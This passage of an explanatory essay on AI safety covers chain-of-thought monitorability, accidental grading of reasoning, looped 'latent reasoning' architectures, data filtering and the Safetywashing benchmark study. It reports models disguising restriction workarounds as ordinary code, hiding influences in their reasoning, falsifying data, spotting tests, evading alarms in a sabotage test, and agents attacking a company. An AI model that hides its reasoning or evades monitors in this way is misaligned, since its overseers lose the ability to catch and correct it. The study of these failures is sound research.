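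The position paper also recommended that companies publish monitorability results in their system cards. OpenAI has since included them in the cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and has released test questions and code so that other developers can report the same figures. The paper's influence is easy to trace here because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues co-wrote it, as Gizmodo notes in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

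### When the rule failed

OpenAI later built an automated system to search its training runs for cases where a model's reasoning had been graded, and it found several violations. Graders had seen the chains of thought of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

OpenAI looked for damage by checking whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores and whether monitorability had fallen during the affected part of training. Neither check showed a clear effect. OpenAI also gave a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer agreed that serious damage was unlikely and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he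 would otherwise have had.

The remaining concern is about rare remarks. A model might write that it wants power in 1 of every 1,000 graded attempts, and the grader might mark it down each time. That would affect only 15 of every million attempts overall, too few to show up in the average score or in a general test of monitorability. In a large enough training run, the model might still learn to stop making such remarks, and OpenAI would lose some of the most useful evidence it could have. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. A better estimate would require knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company keeps secret for commercial reasons.

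Anthropic's lapses affected more of its training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three of them. While training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic apparently did not make it a clear priority to avoid grading the model's reasoning. For Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning to grading in fewer than 1 in 10,000 training samples, mostly near the end of training. Another error exposed it in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

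The last error should have been easy to find. A random sample of 100 episodes would have contained about eight exposed ones on average, with about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing none. The same check would almost certainly have missed the rarer error. Redwood Research guesses that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process to prevent it would have taken one person a couple of weeks. That is very little work for a company of Anthropic's size, so the alignment tax can't explain the failure. A more likely reason is that Anthropic gave readable reasoning low priority because it relied little on such reasoning when it argued that its models were safe.

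These accidents may not be the main problem. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its answers. If he is right, training that makes the answers more presentable would also make the reasoning more presentable, even if no grader saw the reasoning.

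### What changed in GPT-6 Astra

The title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggests that the company once found this limitation reassuring. A model that can't follow an instruction about its chain of thought probably can't disguise a plan there either.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this limitation has weakened. In one test, researchers give a model a question and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to alternate capital and lowercase letters. Astra can do this throughout a long chain of thought. When told not to think about a history question, it filled its reasoning with descriptions of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly.

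The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first row covers chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The next two rows come from a simulation in which both models continued the same tasks from OpenAI's programmers. The last row comes from a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, checked whether the models would falsify data in a simulated study of AI welfare.

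| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its own reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 programming tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Reasoning showed awareness of a possible test, same tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Runs with falsified data | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |

Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody asks it to hide anything. Most of the decline comes from shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. Much of the gap closes when both models reason at the same length, but it remains in a few tests. For example, a patient's opinion may influence Astra's answer to a health question while its reasoning gives an apparently independent argument. When Astra evades a restriction in a programming task, it tends to describe the workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often states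 that it is bypassing the rule.

Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way have become about ten times as long. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch the reasoning off, but a model that can work without written reasoning may write less of it anyway. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can reason at length in a secret code, so the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need little written reasoning.

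OpenAI hasn't established why Astra has greater control over its chain of thought. It is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture are not the cause. This control increased during reinforcement learning, as did the model's ability to work without text. If OpenAI is right, it followed its rule of keeping graders away from the reasoning and still lost some monitorability. The rule removes one incentive for the model to hide its reasoning, but doesn't give it a reason to keep writing that reasoning down.

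Making Astra reason for longer would probably recover much of the loss, but each answer would cost more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* uses the term "monitorability tax" for the similar expense of having a smaller model reason for longer. Customers who want quick, cheap answers have no obvious reason to pay extra for longer reasoning.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, and that this matters more than how easily a monitor can catch bad behavior. In the simulation, Astra had less than half as many serious flags as its predecessor, which supports the claim that it behaves better. However, Astra's reasoning also mentioned a possible test more often, and a model may behave well because it treats a task as a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a possible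 test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

That correction depends on Astra writing down when it suspects a test. A model that writes less may suspect a test without mentioning it, so lower monitorability also weakens the evidence that the model is well behaved. Apollo Research had only three days for its evaluation and found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting. It concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

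In August 2026 OpenAI also announced an expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring, which now covers every outside use of Astra that involves tools. The monitor checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. In a test where researchers told Astra to secretly sabotage OpenAI's systems, it almost never evaded a very sensitive monitor with full access, but it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alarm in the monitoring system that OpenAI actually uses.

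OpenAI now relies on another safeguard for some of the protection that readable reasoning used to provide by itself. The company promises not to accept a further decline in readability "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". It gives no number for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

### Latent reasoning in a released model

Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses a looped architecture, also known as recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, adds that only part of the network loops. A week later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still grouped the design with "architecture rumors", although Pachocki and his colleagues had more or less confirmed it by replying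 that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

Pachocki's main defence was that Astra's depth, the number of layers of processing between one word and the next, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that, by this argument, loops are no worse for monitoring than the same number of extra layers. Companies had been building deeper networks for years, from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and few people had seen this as a danger to monitoring. A model twice as deep as GPT-4 could get about twice as far through a harmful plan before writing anything down, so a monitor would have about half as many chances to notice it.

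This is a reasonable defence of Astra, but a weaker answer to the worry about later models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warns that OpenAI could greatly increase the number of loops and end chain-of-thought monitoring altogether, according to Mynet's *OpenAI’ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*. Other safety experts told Kahn that they were less concerned about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors may copy the technique and take it further. Mynet also reports, third-hand, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed using the technique.

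Companies have strong commercial reasons to use looped models. Kahn cites studies in which these models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. By those figures, a company that refused to use loops would pay 2 to 10 times as much for the same performance. The saving in Astra may be much smaller, because OpenAI has limited its use of the technique. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a leading model's chain of thought.

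If Pachocki is right that OpenAI limited the loops to keep reasoning legible, Astra is a case of safety research restraining a design. But OpenAI might have stopped at about the same depth for other reasons. Each loop uses computing power that could instead produce more written reasoning, and at some point the written reasoning helps more. Models also learn to reason in words partly from human writing, but have no such examples of long reasoning in internal numbers. Astral Codex Ten gives both as reasons why developers don't loop a model until it has an answer.

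Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far (quoted in Hashim (2026), *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The red line was informal, however. The 2025 position paper had asked companies to weigh monitorability and explain their choice of a latent architecture, but had not forbidden it. Pachocki has promised more details about Astra's architecture.

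Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. One possible specification would limit how many layers of processing a model can run between words. That limit would prevent the worst outcome people fear from looping, but it would not have prevented most of what OpenAI measured in Astra if something other than looping caused it.

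### Dangerous knowledge in the training data

Experiments suggest that filtering dangerous text out of pretraining data takes little compute and that its effects are hard to reverse, at least in fairly small models. OpenAI has used such a filter for an open-weight model, as Fortune reported in 2025.

It is harder to tell what companies filter from the training data of models they keep on their own servers. OpenAI writes that it filtered Astra's data, "including to reduce personal information", and Anthropic lists deduplication among its cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In these descriptions, neither company says whether it removed virology papers, how much harmless text it lost, or how the filtering affected the finished model.

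OpenAI also credits part of Astra's better behaviour to the composition of its pretraining data. This may resemble the experiments in which Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI. If so, it would be an important case of adoption. But OpenAI also changed the grading in reinforcement learning, and its comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't separate the two effects.

A developer can also limit a model's dangerous skills by not training it in them. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's model of that name is weaker at cyberattacks and biological tasks partly because the company avoided the relevant training. On many other evaluations it is comparable to Claude Fable 5, which costs twice as much. If so, Opus 5 is a commercial model made deliberately weaker in dangerous areas with little loss elsewhere, which is roughly the aim of filtering.

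AI models will probably gain some skill even in areas their developers did not optimise them for. Anthropic says it did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity, so any skill the model shows there probably comes from its general capabilities.

Anthropic controls who can use the dangerous abilities of its most capable model instead of removing those abilities. It sells the model in "two configurations" (*System Card*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. Because the abilities are still in the model, a thief who copied it would have all of them.

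The adoption inequality predicts this pattern, since few customers miss knowledge about dangerous viruses, while security firms will pay for a model with knowledge of cyberattacks.

### Training models to reason about written rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to consult safety policies while it reasons. OpenAI first gives a model a request along with the relevant policy, and the model works out in its chain of thought how the policy applies. Another model selects the best examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the requests and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In reinforcement learning, a judge model that can see the policy scores the answers.

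For example, someone might ask how to try out a list of card numbers on a payment page. A model trained only to refuse suspicious requests might refuse both a thief checking stolen cards and a shop owner testing the page. A model that reasons about the rule against helping with fraud could suggest the dummy numbers that card companies provide for testing, which would let the owner test the page without helping the thief.

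OpenAI used the method in o3, released in 2025, and says reasoning helps Astra follow the company's guidelines. Astra gave safer answers to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. On this measure there seems to be no alignment tax, but OpenAI changed too much between the two models for anyone to attribute the result to reasoning about rules.

Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution, an approach that grew out of Constitutional AI. The company says Sonnet 5.5's post-training aims to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution's values. This goal combines what customers want with what safety requires, much as the labelers' choices did in RLHF.

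Like other fine-tuning for refusals, both methods are closer to a safeguard than to a new design. They also conflict somewhat with the rule against grading the chain of thought, because fine-tuning on examples of careful, rule-abiding reasoning shows the model what its reasoning should look like. A commenter on Redwood's review of OpenAI suspects that this could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good when it would otherwise have revealed a bad intention, but is unsure how much this matters. OpenAI also trains some models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass the habit on to the newer models.

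### Research or commercial interest

Of the practices developers have adopted, the rule against grading the chain of thought can most plausibly be credited to safety research. OpenAI cites a research result as its reason for the rule and has built a tool to enforce it. But the chain of thought itself came from efforts to improve performance, so the research persuaded OpenAI to protect a safety benefit it hadn't planned.

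The other two practices are easier to explain without safety research. A company that sells a chatbot would want it to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, if only to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The company would also want it to stop refusing harmless requests, because customers complain. Safety researchers worked out methods that do both and may have brought them into use earlier, but nobody outside the companies knows what their product teams would have done without this research.

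Readable reasoning also helps companies investigate incidents, so a company that has had one has a strong interest in preserving it. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, made this point to Kahn when he called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless".

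How much readers should infer from the companies' statements depends on how far they trust the companies. Redwood's reviewer considered three ways to read OpenAI's account of its accidental grading. If readers assume that the missing details favour the company, the account looks very reasonable. If they ignore claims without published evidence, it looks a little worse, and if they suspect the company of choosing what to reveal, it isn't convincing at all. Trust also affects how much readers should infer from OpenAI's claim that Astra's architecture did not cause the model's greater control over its reasoning. OpenAI could support that claim by publishing a comparison of two models trained in the same way, one with loops and one without.

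## Evidence from benchmarks, publication counts and expert surveys

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A company that announces a better score on a safety benchmark may only have built a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. To find out how easily this could happen, they measured which safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable.

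### How the Safetywashing study works

Ren and colleagues first gave 26 chat models twelve tests of capability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardised the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which put easy and hard tests on the same scale. They then combined the twelve results into one number for each model:

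capability score = *w*₁ × *z*₁ + *w*₂ × *z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂ × *z*₁₂

Each *z* is a standardised test score. The weights *w*, whose squares add up to 1, spread the models as far apart as possible. The result is a single number for each model, called the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. When no models tie, the rank correlation is:

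correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models. The correlation is 1 if both rankings are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

In an invented example, five models take two capability tests and two safety tests. One safety test measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

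| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.1 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 65 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 55 | −0.4 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.4 | 50 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.1 | 65 | 55 |

With only two capability tests, each gets a weight of about 0.71. Model B is half a standard deviation below average in mathematics and half above it in knowledge, so its capability score is 0. The models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, except that B and C swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks, the squared rank differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 0. A developer could expect a more capable model to score better on truthfulness, but not on jailbreaks.

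### Which benchmarks rose with capability

The capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The table gives some of their results for chat models, where a higher score always means safer.

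| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by an AI | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two replies people prefer | 0.62 |
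| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| RuLES, hostile prompts | Keeping to rules when a user tries to get round them | 0.16 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text adventure games | About −0.5 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −0.88 |

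Training compute predicted many of these scores about as well as capability did, and its correlation with TruthfulQA scores was 0.83. More capable models also gave more flattering answers to users and more accurate answers about dangerous biology, so a developer who relied on general progress would have improved some kinds of safety and worsened others.

The way researchers score a property can decide the result. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also depends on accuracy:

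Brier score = calibration error + average of *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model's confidence is always 80% and it is right 80% of the time, while another's is always 95% and it is right 95% of the time. Both have a calibration error of 0, but the first has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second about 0.05. The second model looks better calibrated by Brier score only because it answers more questions correctly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

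### Later tests with other models

The 26 models were all open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, and eight of them were different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested a more varied set of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and partly confirmed the result. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour resembled rankings on capability tests more than they resembled each other. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after it.

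Such a mix-up can occur with BBQ, a test of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and both mistakes lower its accuracy score equally. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by this score gives results closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Companies often report this score as their only result on bias when they release a model.

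They also found that benchmarks that use a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure different things. Some of the agreement between safety tests may therefore come from the scoring method, a problem unrelated to capability.

Agents need different tests because they can do harm through their actions as well as their answers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when the score counted only the safe records that a model correctly judged safe. On R-Judge's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of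 21 models.

Small samples can also mislead. The correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. With more models, they also found that models with higher scores on two knowledge tests completed more customer-service tasks but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The knowledge scores had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding such behaviour.

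Other results suggest that "safety" isn't a single quantity that could rise or fall with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate abilities explained 77% of the variation, while a single ability explained 47%. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. A developer claiming progress in safety therefore has to specify which kind of safety improved.

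### Why a correlation can't test a design

A correlation across the models that companies have built can't show what any one training method did, because those models also differ in size, data and much else. Suppose somebody uses a new method to train a sixth model, F, for the example above. F has a capability score of 0.1, for which the trend among the other five models predicts a truthfulness score of about 47. F scores 60, which is much higher, yet the correlation across all six models is 0.89, almost the same as before. To find out whether the method was responsible, researchers would need to compare F with an equally capable model trained in the usual way.

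Experiments have produced such exceptions on real benchmarks. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 without being more capable overall. Knowledge of dangerous biology also rises with capability, but the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data lacked it, with no apparent loss of other capabilities. A weak correlation proves just as little about a design. A test that assigned random scores would have a correlation with capability near 0, and Ren and colleagues agree that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

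Successful safety research may even produce a strong correlation between safety and capability. If every company adopts a method that makes larger models harder to attack, resistance to attack will rise with capability. Ren and colleagues recognise this possibility, and suggest judging new techniques partly by whether they tie safety to scale. Researchers could then turn to other problems. Bengio claims that a Scientist AI would become safer as it grows, which would also produce this kind of correlation.

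A gain in safety still has value when it comes with capability, since a model that invents fewer facts misleads fewer people, whatever the reason for the improvement. But the correlation raises doubts about how much research on that problem adds, because ordinary progress might soon have brought the same gain. Ren and colleagues, who include both Hendrycks and Mazeika, advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow. This is sensible advice for choosing a topic, but a design that makes models both safer and more capable could still be worth having if companies would not otherwise have found it.

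They are particularly critical of scalable oversight, the research on supervising AI whose work is hard to check. In their view, people increasingly use the term for process-based feedback that improves mathematics scores. The criticism fits OpenAI's 2023 study of step-by-step supervision, which measured only whether final answers were correct. It is less fair to DeepMind's earlier study, which also measured how often correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

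Ren and colleagues also doubt that researchers will keep comparing methods on the same model, because such norms have lapsed before. They prefer benchmarks that remove the influence of capability by design, as calibration error does. Such benchmarks would make companies' announcements more informative. But they couldn't replace a comparison of two equally capable models, because a company might improve its score on even a well-designed benchmark by adding a safeguard to the standard design.

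### What companies publish

Counts of papers show what researchers work on. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed technical research from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 if one of the companies had posted the paper on its website or if the first author worked there. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best.

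| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

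Only two papers, or 3%, count as safety by design. Delaney and colleagues define this category narrowly, as the search for fundamentally safer alternatives to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It covers AI with formal proofs of safety, mathematical theories of agency, and computer emulations of the human brain. RLHF and Constitutional AI, which change how developers train a neural network, belong to the category for human feedback. Adding all 31 papers in that category would raise the share to 41%, but that would be too high because some of them study methods of supervision that companies can't yet use in products. The 3% figure is therefore evidence that companies published little on new foundations for AI, but not that they ignored safer designs.

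Delaney and colleagues attribute the pattern to what companies stand to gain in reputation, regulatory compliance and usefulness. Research on human feedback does well on all three because it helps prevent embarrassing or illegal replies and makes a chatbot much more helpful. Safety by design gets little public attention, and regulators can't easily require speculative research. Safety by design is also unlikely to improve products soon, and the first systems it produces may be less capable than ordinary ones. In the adoption inequality, it therefore has a small gain from safety and a large alignment tax.

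The review predicted that companies would continue to neglect safety-by-design research unless their incentives changed, and that progress might depend on governments, philanthropists and universities. Events since are broadly consistent with this. OpenAI has published work on sparse transformers and Google DeepMind on MONA, but both approaches still use deep learning. The more radical proposals have relied on money from outside the companies, including £59 million from ARIA for Safeguarded AI.

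A count of papers is a rough guide to what companies do. They may keep useful methods secret from competitors or not bother to write up a change that works. The search also missed some published research. DeepMind had studied how AI systems cooperate, for example, but its papers didn't qualify, in some cases because their titles lacked the right words or their first authors worked elsewhere. A paper also doesn't show that a company used the method. The count would give three papers on debate more weight than one paper on a training rule that the company applies to every model.

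### What experts' rankings can add

Correlations and counts can't show which research deserves more effort. Delaney and colleagues consulted specialists on their categories but did not try to judge how promising each approach was. A survey of researchers can collect such judgements, but a ranking by importance doesn't show whether an area is distinct from general progress, because a researcher may consider truthfulness vital and still expect companies to improve it without help. To be useful here, a survey needs separate questions about how much success in an area would raise general capability and whether companies would do the work anyway.

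Experts may find the question about capability hard to answer. Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments on both sides for most of the areas they studied. Some people expect a superintelligent system to recognize any trick, so that greater capability would bring robustness without separate work. Others reply that attackers improve as well. These arguments apply equally to tests with altered or misleading text and to jailbreaks. However, chat models' scores on one of the older text tests had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while their resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly as capability rose.

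Specialists can also misjudge particular methods. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues expected that leaving dangerous text out of the training data would probably work less well than unlearning. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues' retraining experiments suggested that it works better. Surveys could allow for such mistakes by asking researchers to predict the results of planned experiments and giving more weight to the rankings of those who predicted well.
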